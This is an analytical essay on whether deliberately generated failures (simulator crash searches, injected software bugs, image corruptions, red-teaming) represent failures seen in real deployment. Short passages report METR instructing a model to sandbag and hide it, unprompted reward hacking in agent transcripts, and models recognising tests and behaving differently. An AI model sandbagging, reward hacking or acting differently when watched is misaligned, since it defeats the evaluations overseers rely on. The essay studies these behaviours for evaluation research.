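# Do synthetically generated failure cases represent the failures that occur naturally in deployment?

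## What is a synthetic failure, and what would it have to match?

People who build software, driverless cars and language models learn from failures but rarely have enough of them to study, so they create their own. They attack a system, search a simulator for crashes, corrupt the inputs, break a component, or tell a model to misbehave. The practice is old in software engineering and routine in AI. Whether these synthetic failures resemble natural ones depends on what kind of resemblance one needs.

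*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) generates collisions between a car and a pedestrian in a simulator. The car approaches a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road. A search program controls how the pedestrian accelerates and how much error enters the car's sensor readings, and it tries sequences of these until the car hits the pedestrian. The scoring rule that guides the search deducts 10,000 points from a run that ends without a collision, plus 1,000 times the distance left between car and pedestrian. It also deducts more points at each step the further the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors stray from an assumed average. The highest-scoring run is therefore the most likely collision under the programmers' own model of pedestrians and sensors. In one of the three set-ups, the pedestrian mostly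 just keeps walking, and the car hits them because its driving program ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

The other collision happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour near an elementary school when a nine-year-old got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and crossed quickly between two of the vehicles. The Waymo braked and struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

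In both events, someone on foot enters the road from the side and the car does not stop in time, but the details differ a lot. The simulated road has no other vehicles, so nothing hides the pedestrian, and the driving program is a simple model that Koren and colleagues themselves call unsafe. The cause of the real crash had not been determined when the Board published its account. The road-safety regulator NHTSA, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), set out to investigate whether the car drove cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time.

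The simulated crash is a *synthetic failure*, one that someone causes on purpose, by attack, search, perturbation, fault injection or instruction. The crash in Santa Monica is a *natural failure*, one that arises in ordinary use or training without anyone trying to cause it. A natural failure is close to what software engineers call a residual bug, which *PyResBugs* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori, 2025) defines as a defect that escapes testing and later surfaces in production.

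The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs and situations a system encounters in real use, each as frequent as it is there. The *test distribution* is the mix that a test or search procedure produces. For the simulated car, it consists of one crosswalk, one or two pedestrians, and movements that the search selected because they lead to a collision. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it later receives.

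Real attacks on public chatbots are an awkward case for these definitions, because attackers cause these failures deliberately, but the failures still belong to the deployment distribution. A developer's own attacks on such a system have to match those of hostile strangers, which differ from the errors that ordinary users run into.

### Five ways to make a failure

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail. Automated red-teaming of language models commonly starts with a set of prompts and alters them to make a bad answer more likely. According to *PersonaTeaming* (2025), earlier methods aimed to cover many topics and styles of attack but did not account for whom the prompts were meant to represent. Red-teaming therefore over-produces whatever works against the target, often in wordings that few ordinary users would choose. An automated attacker can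 also end up repeating a few tricks. For this reason, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks the mix of attacks as well as their success rate.

An *adversarial search*, such as the crosswalk program, is an automated procedure that looks for inputs on which a system fails. Searches in driving simulators typically vary the other road users and the features of the road (*From Conflicts to Collisions*, 2026). Many search methods converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave others unexplored, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies as their main drawback. Searches also produce too many crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du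 and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks into a car that has already stopped.

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to an ordinary input, such as noise added to a photograph or one altered word in a sentence. Perturbations are easy to make, and the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much. But the method mostly suits changes that someone can write in a few lines of code, so it over-produces failures from a single, simple, repeatable disturbance. Rain on a lens at dusk, by contrast, changes many things in a picture at once. Perturbation is also easy to combine with search. For example, the crosswalk program perturbs the sensor readings by adding errors to them, and it searches over those errors.

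*Fault injection* means breaking part of a system to see how the rest copes. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* lists the usual methods: error codes, exceptions, flipped bits, random values, and values at the edge of the permitted range. Other tools plant mistakes in the program itself. These planted faults are often too crude to represent real bugs. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* points out that regression tests (the checks programmers rerun after each change) would catch many of them every time, whereas a bug that reaches users has already slipped past such checks.

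Developers can also instruct or specially train a language model to misbehave, which is called *induced misbehaviour*. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used instructions for part of MALT, its collection of labelled transcripts of AI agents at work. It told Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and to leave no sign of this in its code or outputs. The model's written reasoning often mentioned that the user had told it to sabotage the task, so METR used a second model to remove those remarks. METR warns that many of the examples are still obvious. A model that sabotaged a task without being told to would have more reason to be subtle.

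### Four senses of "represent"

People use the word "representative" loosely. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) sorts out its meanings, starting from a list that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller drew up in 1979. One meaning is a bare assertion that the data are representative, which the paper nicknames the Emperor's new clothes. Two others apply directly to failures. A sample has *coverage* if it holds at least one case from every relevant group, and it is a *miniature* if the groups also appear in their true proportions. A collection of synthetic failures could easily have coverage without being a miniature. Failures can also be compared by what caused them and by what they look like from outside, so it helps to keep four senses of "represent" apart.

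The weakest requirement is possibility, meaning that the failure can also happen in real use. For example, a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car. One matching natural failure establishes possibility, but failing to find one proves little because natural failures are scarce. Possibility also doesn't guarantee coverage, since a hundred synthetic failures may all be possible and still miss most of what goes wrong in practice.

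It is hard to define when two failures have the same cause. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) observe that programmers identify a fault by the change that removed it, although endless other changes would have had the same effect. They instead use the *failure region*, the set of failing inputs that a given change to the program removes. This suggests treating a synthetic and a natural failure as having the same cause if one repair removes both, though the answer will depend on the repair chosen. For example, Koren and colleagues suggest making their simulated car sense beyond the kerb. That would deal with the pedestrian who walks into the road from an open pavement, but it might do little for a child hidden by a stopped SUV. Failures that share a cause or mechanism in this way make up a *failure type*.

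Synthetic failures could also match natural ones in proportion, with each type occurring as often relative to the others as it does in real use. Corso and colleagues inadvertently show that the proportions a search returns depend on the score that guides it. In a set-up with two cars and two pedestrians, their search returned 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. They then changed the score to reward failures unlike the earlier ones and ran the search for the same number of iterations. This time a pedestrian caused 15 failures, the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian in 4, and the second car followed the first too closely in 6. Only the score had changed between the runs, not the crosswalk or the driving program, and neither set of counts is an estimate of what happens at real crossings.

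The remaining sense is appearance, meaning that the synthetic failure looks the same to a detector as a natural one. The detector may be a *monitor*, a model or program that reads another system's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. It may also be a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on its way to an answer). Whether two failures look the same depends on what the detector reads. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it is supposed to sabotage a task and then slips a mistake into its code. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect that statement, but one that reads only the code has just an ordinary-looking mistake to judge. Simulators also leave marks on the failures they produce. One of the two search methods that Koren and colleagues tried could not bring the sensor noise down to exactly zero, so its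 crashes contained faint, apparently purposeless noise throughout. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists separately from poor coverage and biased selection.

### What each use requires

When the goal is to find bugs, a synthetic failure only has to be possible in real use. If it is, the flaw behind it is real, and it matters little that the search found the same flaw 25 times. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing, and they caution that testers who uncover many failures that almost never occur in operation will spend their time on repairs that barely improve the software. They acknowledge that this argument judges a bug's importance by its frequency alone. A crash that kills someone may be worth preventing however rare it is.

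Training or testing a detector requires a closer match. The synthetic failures have to look like natural ones, or the detector will learn to rely on features that natural failures lack. They should also have the same causes, because surface details vary from case to case, and a detector tuned to the underlying mechanism is more likely to work when they do. The harmless cases in the test need to be realistic too.

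A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures. If a detector catches a share *t* of failures and has a false positive rate *f*, its precision at a base rate *b* is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Even if synthetic failures match natural ones in cause and appearance, a monitor's precision in deployment can't be known without the real base rate of failures. If a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, about 95% of its flags are correct on a test set in which half the runs are failures. In deployment, where perhaps one run in a hundred is a failure, the same monitor would raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones over 10,000 runs, a precision of about 15%.

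An estimate of how often a system will fail has to reflect how often each kind of input occurs in deployment. The direct method is to test the software on the same statistical distribution of inputs that it will meet in operation and wait for failures to occur, which Frankl and colleagues call operational testing. The alternative is to search for failures and then correct for the search, for instance with importance weights, which divide how common each case is in deployment by how common it is in the test. Without such a correction, finding failures does not measure their rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. Finding the most likely failure does not give the rate either, because the probability of a crash is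 a sum over all the ways of crashing, and the most likely one may account for only a small part of it.

### Artificial, selected and recorded cases

Test cases can be unrepresentative even when they come from real users. OpenAI tested the safeguards on its image generators GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare with artificial cases, which were prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. OpenAI also tests its chat models on selected cases, in a set called Challenging Prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this set consists of real users' prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI cautions that neither set of results reflects average traffic, and the difference can be very large. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model gave an unsafe answer to about 18% of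 the challenging prompts on harassment. On prompts meant to mirror ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy.

Artificial and selected prompts depart from the deployment distribution for different reasons. An artificial prompt may ask for something no user ever asks for, or ask in a way no user would. A selected prompt is realistic in content and wording, but selection distorts how often such prompts appear. It favors prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, and may miss weaknesses that only the new model has. If the testers recorded how they chose the prompts, they could in principle weight them back to their true frequencies. Artificial prompts usually have no known frequency to weight by.

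The only natural failures available for comparison are those that somebody noticed and wrote down, and they are a biased sample too. The Santa Monica crash is in NHTSA's files because a standing order required Waymo to report it; the regulator's summary counts one incident from that report and none from any other channel. If the child had jumped back in time, there might have been nothing to report. *PyResBugs* pairs every bug with its corrected version, so it cannot include bugs that nobody has fixed. OpenAI measures factual errors partly on conversations that users flagged as wrong, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to flag it.

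METR's transcripts show how such a bias can affect a comparison. Alongside the induced cases, MALT holds 103 unprompted examples of *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in its grading instead of doing the task. They are natural in that nobody was trying to cause them, though the tasks were tests. METR found them by following up odd scores, having models classify transcripts, and searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and it says that the number of examples does not indicate the base rate. It also looked for unprompted sandbagging and found none, but it thinks that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript. A keyword search favours misbehaviour accompanied by talk of misbehaviour, so the natural cases it finds may resemble induced cases more than the undetected ones do.

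## Do faults injected into software resemble the bugs programmers make?

A bug, or fault, is a mistake in the code that causes a failure only when some input triggers it. Software is a good place to compare synthetic failures with natural ones because a project's version history usually preserves the code from before and after each bug fix. Researchers can run the same tests on the original buggy code and on copies of the repaired code with artificial bugs injected.

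Many of these comparisons concern *mutation testing*, a way to measure how good a program's tests are. The course notes *Lecture 2* illustrate it with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*:

```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

Suppose the only test calls the function with 1 and 2 and checks that it returns 1. A mutation tool makes one small change to the code, which produces a *mutant*, and runs the test again. If the tool changes "<" to ">", the function returns 2, the test fails, and the tool counts the mutant as caught. If the tool deletes the first two lines, the function always returns *b*. The test catches this mutant too, but a test with 2 and 1 would have missed it, because *b* would then be the right answer. A third mutant, with "<=" in place of "<", takes a different path only when the two numbers are equal, and then it returns the same value as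 the original, so no test can catch it.

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests catch, ideally excluding those that no test could catch. Here it is two out of two for the test with 1 and 2, and one out of two for the test with 2 and 1. The score is useful only if tests that catch small artificial bugs also catch real ones, an assumption known as the coupling effect. Mutants don't have to resemble real bugs for this to hold, as long as the same tests catch both. The score also counts every mutant equally, however rarely users would trigger it, so it can't be used to estimate how often the program will fail.

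### Do tests that catch mutants catch real bugs?

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared injected faults with real bugs in Space, a program of nearly 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency. Space came with 38 known bugs, most of which its developers had corrected during testing and use. The researchers generated mutants, copies of the program with one injected fault each, for every line where one of their rules applied, and kept every tenth. They also drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each. On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs.

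They also tried seven smaller programs in which people had planted bugs by hand, aiming for realism. The suites caught an average of 90% to 99% of the mutants, depending on the program, but only 63% to 93% of the planted bugs. The planted bugs were harder to catch at least partly because the team that planted them had thrown out any that 350 or more of its tests could catch, so the gap doesn't show that people imagine harder bugs than they make.

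One program with 38 bugs is limited evidence. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept a bug only if a test reproduced it and they could separate the fix from unrelated edits. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except for one added test that exposes the bug. If the coupling effect holds, adding that test should also catch some mutants that the suite had missed. This happened for 73% of the bugs.

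Some of that agreement comes from code coverage alone, because a new test often runs code that no earlier test had run and catches mutants there. The new test caught additional mutants in 94% of the pairs where it reached new code, compared with 59% of the pairs where it did not. In the latter group, it caught only about two more mutants on average.

The other 27% of the bugs, 95 in all, had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation rules could imitate 32 of them. In one of these, a programmer had called the function that finds the first dot in a name instead of the function that finds the last. They saw no workable rule for the remaining 63. More than half of those were wrong algorithms, which the developers had to rewrite or modify. In another of the 63, the programmer had checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product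 with zero. The product of two non-zero numbers can come out as zero if it overflows the space the computer allots to it. A tool that swaps one symbol at a time is unlikely to produce that mistake.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real bug. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites catch more of both mutants and real bugs. They tested suites on 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and catching the real bug were between 0.35 and 0.75. They fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites with the same number of tests.

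This is consistent with the matching averages that Andrews and colleagues found, which also came from suites of equal size. Mutants and real bugs can be equally hard to catch on average even if a suite's success at catching one poorly predicts its success at catching the other. According to Papadakis and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla re-examined Space and its 38 bugs in 2011 and found only a weak correlation between the two.

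Papadakis and colleagues still found a benefit from high mutation scores when they compared the highest-scoring tenth of test suites with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were more likely to catch the real bug, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. They were not significantly more likely to catch 93 of the 231 Java bugs and 9 of the 68 C bugs. Mutants therefore seem decent for guiding improvements to a test suite, but much weaker as a substitute for real bugs in experiments that rank testing methods.

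The mix of mutants may be the reason. Papadakis and colleagues scored how similarly each mutant and the real bug behaved using the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that catch both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that catch each. If 100 tests catch a mutant, and only 4 of those and no others catch the real bug, the coefficient is 4/√(100 × 4), or 0.2. For half of the real bugs, at least one mutant scored 0.9 or higher, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. Judging mutants by that 1% is a little harsh, since a program can have many possible bugs and nobody would expect most mutants to match one particular bug. Some of the others may well resemble bugs that nobody has found yet. Still, a mutation score gives the few close matches no more weight than the rest, so mutants do well on what the previous section called possibility but badly on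 proportion.

### Bugs that survive until release

When engineers use fault injection to see whether a system copes with a broken part, the injected faults should resemble bugs that get past testing and reach users.

In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues describe a study of 668 bugs fixed after release in 12 open-source programs, ranging from a text editor to the Linux kernel. In 64% of the bugs some code was missing, in 33% it was wrong, and in under 3% it was unnecessary. A tool that mostly swaps operators and constants will therefore produce too many bugs with wrong code and too few with missing code. The broad categories of bug were distributed much as in an earlier study of large database and operating-system code. Faulty algorithms, for instance, made up 40% of the bugs in one study and 43% in the other, although missing or wrong checks differed more, at 25%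 and 17%. This rough agreement is useful because few teams have recorded enough of their own bugs to work out what to inject.

According to *Emulation of Software Faults*, the full report of the study, a large percentage of the bugs fall into well-defined classes. Natella's 2011 doctoral thesis on fault injection lists 18 specific types that cover 67.6% of the bugs. The most common type is a missing "if" together with the statements that depend on it. The injection technique G-SWFIT draws its fault types from this list, so it should at least produce the right kinds of mistakes.

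G-SWFIT can still put faults in the wrong places. It injects a fault wherever the code has a suitable structure, whereas real bugs survive mainly where the code is complicated or was lightly tested. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* reports more than 3.8 million runs on three real systems, in which the existing regression tests consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. The share varies a great deal. The earlier *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) injected over 40,000 faults into a database system and concluded that 15% would not realistically escape testing. Natella proposes using a classification algorithm to choose the locations. Filtering out the easily caught faults helps, but it doesn't prove that the rest are realistic, because released bugs have more in common than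 escaping the tests.

G-SWFIT also leaves out bugs that depend on timing or on the state of the whole system. Natella cites studies in which these make up 20% to 40% of the bugs in complex software. In an air-traffic-control system, most of the faults that G-SWFIT injected took effect early in the run and affected a process and its backup copies in the same way, so the experiments never exercised 35% of the system's states. When Natella controlled the conditions that trigger the faults, the untested share fell to as little as 5%. Bugs that depend on timing or system state are probably scarce in the Java collection too, since each bug there needed a test that could reproduce it. *Emulating representative software vulnerabilities using field data* cites earlier research in which fault injection could imitate only a minority of security flaws.

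### Bugs written by language models

A model trained on real code might write more natural bugs than a fixed rule does. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) question the assumption, common in this work, that a fault is realistic if its code looks like the code of a real one. Changing one character can break a program completely, and a long rewrite may leave its behaviour almost unchanged, so a fault's appearance can be a misleading guide to its effect.

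*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore also evaluates a language model's mutants by their behaviour. It checks whether the tests that reveal a real bug also catch the mutants, and it measures the share of mutants coupled to real bugs and the average Ochiai coefficient. The average is a demanding measure because one good match among a hundred poor ones barely raises it.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) aims instead to expose weaknesses in tests. It gives a language model a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and has the model write a bug that those tests miss. A much stronger set of tests then checks whether the program is wrong. This addresses the complaint that injected faults are too easy to catch. But the 542 problems come from EvalPlus, a collection of short Python exercises, which the researchers chose over a collection of real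 bugs because it let them classify mutants without manual review. Success would show that the model can find gaps in tests, but not that programmers leave the same bugs in those gaps. The bugs are also the product of a search, since the model tailors them to get past particular tests.

### Training a bug detector on injected bugs

A test suite runs the program, so a mutant only has to behave like a real bug to be useful for evaluating one. A learned bug detector takes the code itself as input, so it can learn any regular difference between injected and real bugs.

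*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studies detectors for three simple mistakes in Python: using the wrong variable, using the wrong operator, and passing arguments in the wrong order. Developers of such detectors usually take correct functions, inject bugs into copies of them, and train a model to tell the two apart. These detectors reach over 90% accuracy on new injected bugs. But on real software repositories, two earlier teams measured precision of 2% and of less than 10%, so more than 90% of the warnings were false in both cases.

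Jingxuan He and colleagues attribute bug detectors' poor performance on real code to two kinds of distribution shift. Real bugs differ from injected ones, and they are much rarer than bugs in the training data. The researchers trained CuBERT, a language model for code, on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with an injected wrong variable. It was close to perfect on a test set made in the same way. When they replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, keeping the proportion of buggy functions the same, precision dropped by 7 percentage points and *recall*, the share of buggy functions that the detector flags, dropped by 56. They then added a large amount of clean code to imitate real repositories, and precision fell to 3%.

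The earlier monitor, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, helps explain why the two changes do such different damage. A bug detector with the same rates has 94.7% precision if half the functions are buggy. If one function in a thousand is buggy, it correctly flags 90 functions in a batch of 100,000 and wrongly flags 4,995, so its precision is about 1.8%.

Now suppose that real bugs are unlike the injected ones, and that the detector catches only 34% of them, a fall of 56 points.

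| | Half of functions buggy | One in 1,000 buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of bugs | 94.7% precision | 1.8% precision |
| Catches 34% of bugs | 87.2% precision | 0.7% precision |

On the balanced set, a detector that misses most real bugs loses only about 7 points of precision, a drop that would be easy to overlook if precision were the only measure. In the right-hand column, precision is very low either way, and making the injected bugs more realistic could at best raise it from 0.7% to 1.8%. Useful precision there requires fewer false flags. For half of its warnings to be correct, a detector that catches 90% of the bugs can flag no more than about one in 1,100 clean functions. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers of false or harmful text.

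He and his colleagues tried to fix both problems by training in two phases. In the first, the model learns from about 150,000 injected bugs of each type and an equal number of correct functions. In the second, it learns from a few hundred real bugs among many more functions with no recorded bug. For wrong variables, there were 626 real bugs and 118,888 such functions. The training penalty also gives less weight to functions for which the model already assigns a high probability to the right answer. If that probability is *p*, the usual penalty is multiplied by (1 − *p*)², which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.9. For wrong variables, removing this weighting lowered precision only from 64.8% to 64.2%, a far smaller effect than that of the choice of training data.

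He and colleagues tested each version on repositories not used to train it. For wrong-variable bugs, the test set contained 336 real examples and 61,539 functions with no recorded bug. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Training data | Real bugs caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, balanced | 119 | about 3,350 | 3.4% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | none |
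| Injected and real bugs mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 5.7% |
| Injected bugs, balanced, then injected bugs among mostly clean code | 21 | 38 | 35.6% |
| Injected bugs, balanced, then real bugs among mostly clean code | 46 | 25 | 64.8% |

The fourth row shows the effect of the base rate alone. Adding a second training phase with a realistic amount of clean code removed almost all the false flags, even though every bug in training was artificial, but it also made the detector flag very little. Replacing the second batch of injected bugs with real ones more than doubled the number of bugs caught and cut the false flags further. Injected bugs still helped, since the model trained on real bugs alone never flagged anything. Mixing all the data together failed because the injected bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones.

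The improvement came with lower recall. The full method found 14% of the wrong-variable bugs, compared with 35% for the detector trained only on injected bugs. For wrong operators, recall fell only from 49% to 44%, while precision rose from 9.7% to 52.3%.

He and colleagues also tested injected bugs from BugLab, a system that trains a bug-writing model alongside a detector. When BugLab's bugs replaced randomly injected ones, another type of detector's recall on wrong-variable bugs rose from 36% to 51%. But when they counted only warnings that pointed to the right place in the code, recall was about 16% with random bugs and 15% with BugLab's. Precision was near 1% in both cases. BugLab trains its bug-writing model without real bugs, so the model has no direct way to learn what they look like.

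The 64.8% precision depends on the test's base rate of about one bug in 184 functions. The base rate is that high because the researchers drew the test from repositories where they had found real bugs. They cite a ratio of roughly one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones in practice. At that ratio, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 14%. A scan of 1,118 other repositories gave a more encouraging result. It produced 427 warnings about wrong variables, and the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, finding 50 bugs, 10 code quality problems and 40 false alarms. Perhaps bugs are more common than recorded fixes, since a function with no recorded fix may still contain a bug.

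For wrong operators, the same kind of check found 6 bugs, 80 code quality problems and 14 false alarms. Most of these warnings concerned comparisons that usually work but break Python's coding conventions. The detector had learned to flag them because developers had corrected such comparisons, and the training set included those corrections as fixes of real bugs.

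## Does resistance to artificial perturbations predict resistance to natural changes?

Developers of image classifiers use perturbations much as software engineers use mutants. They take photographs that a model usually classifies correctly, damage them in a controlled way, and count how many the model then misclassifies. They hope that a model that performs well on the damaged photographs will also perform well under the changes that occur in deployment, such as a different camera, an odd angle or bad weather.

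Much of this research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard test covers 1,000 categories. Artificial tests alter existing photographs. ImageNet-C, the best known, applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Other tests use adversarial perturbations, tiny pixel changes that a program computes to make a particular model fail.

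Natural tests here are simply those that use unaltered images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Some other tests use neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but which a classifier may label differently. Others use renditions of objects, such as paintings, toys and embroidery. Researchers still chose the images, so none of these collections is a deployment distribution.

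### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Seven were natural shifts, and the artificial ones included 38 kinds of corruption and adversarial changes to pixels. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with a feature meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than usual.

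A model that is better in general tends to do better on every test, which makes robustness hard to isolate. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new photographs, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher score on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They plotted the standard models' accuracy on the shifted test against their accuracy on the ordinary one and fitted a line, after rescaling both accuracies with the logit function, log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). If β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy *x*, the *effective robustness* of a model *f* is

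ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicts 68% for the first model above and 76% for the second, their effective robustness is 7 points and zero.

On ImageNetV2, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly, with an *r*² that rounds to 1.00. Taori and colleagues then tested whether the non-standard models' effective robustness to artificial changes correlated with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For image corruptions the correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial pixels it was −0.05. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

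These correlations are low partly because hardly any model was far from the line on ImageNetV2, which left little variation for any test to predict. But several models that had become much more robust to corruptions showed little or no added robustness on the new photographs, which still counts against the artificial tests.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. One model trained on 11,000 image categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A model trained on 300 million of Google's images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 the line predicted, but another trained on the same images did slightly worse than predicted. The amount of data alone didn't seem to matter, since training models on as little as a thirty-second of the ImageNet training set lowered their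 accuracy but did not change their effective robustness.

On two sets of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, so resistance to tiny artificial changes did carry over to tiny natural ones. But this training also made the models less accurate overall. On the first set, they scored on average 8.5 points lower than comparable models without it, so the extra robustness is of little practical use.

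### Which perturbation, and which natural change?

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim that robustness to artificial changes doesn't transfer. They collected 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, called ImageNet-R, and tested training methods that distort the training pictures. One method, AugMix, combines simple edits at random, and another, DeepAugment, passes pictures through an image-processing network whose internals have been scrambled. A standard classifier got 63.9% of the renditions wrong. Training with both methods together reduced its error to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same objects barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%.

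Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. They then trained classifiers to recognise types of business from North American storefronts. The standard model's error was 27.2% on North American storefronts and 56.7% on French ones, and AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%. Distorting the texture of training pictures seems to prepare a model for natural changes in texture, but it offers little help with unfamiliar architecture.

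The disagreement with Taori and colleagues is therefore mostly about which natural changes to consider. When they applied their own measure, effective robustness, to ImageNet-R, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix scored 11.2 points. The improvement is real by either standard, but it doesn't appear on new, ordinary photographs.

A later study conflicts with Taori and colleagues more directly. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for the mix of corruptions that best predicts natural robustness. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by whether training on one also protects a model against another. The groups included blurs, colour distortions, lighting changes and spatial changes such as rotation. They then randomly assembled thousands of small benchmarks and tested how well each predicted the losses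 of 21 models on five natural test sets.

Benchmarks with more varied corruptions correlated better with the natural tests. The average correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two groups, 0.716 for those with one corruption from each group, and 0.748 for those with three from each group. Two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and a related one that uses sequences of slightly altered images, had correlations of 0.702 and 0.650. I would not rely much on differences this small from only 21 models, but it makes sense that variety would help, because a benchmark that is mostly noise and blur gives too much weight to one kind of weakness.

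On ImageNetV2, however, the two existing benchmarks had correlations of 0.857 and 0.920, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions. Much of the gap is probably due to how robustness was measured. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting the loss predicted from a model's ordinary accuracy. They report checking that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the set runs from a small network to a much larger one with extra training data, so differences in general quality may still account for part of the correlation. Test suite size similarly inflated correlations in the mutation studies, where the correlations between mutation scores and real bugs mostly vanished among suites of equal size. The choice of models also differed between the two robustness studies, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two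 explanations.

The better measure depends on the decision. Someone choosing between finished models cares about accuracy under natural conditions, whatever its source, and a corruption benchmark may rank the candidates reasonably well. Effective robustness is needed to judge whether a training method has made a model robust, because otherwise any general improvement in accuracy will look like a gain in robustness.

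### Test sets made from one model's mistakes

Another way to get a hard test is to keep only the items that an existing model got wrong, much as OpenAI does for its Challenging Prompts. This can also distort comparisons between models.

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A tester keeps the 200 that A got wrong, then trains a fresh copy of A and tests it alongside B and a weaker model, C.

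| | Correct among the 200 kept | Correct among the other 800 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, retrained | 40 (20%) | 760 | 800 (80%) |
| B | 80 (40%) | 720 | 800 (80%) |
| C | 70 (35%) | 680 | 750 (75%) |

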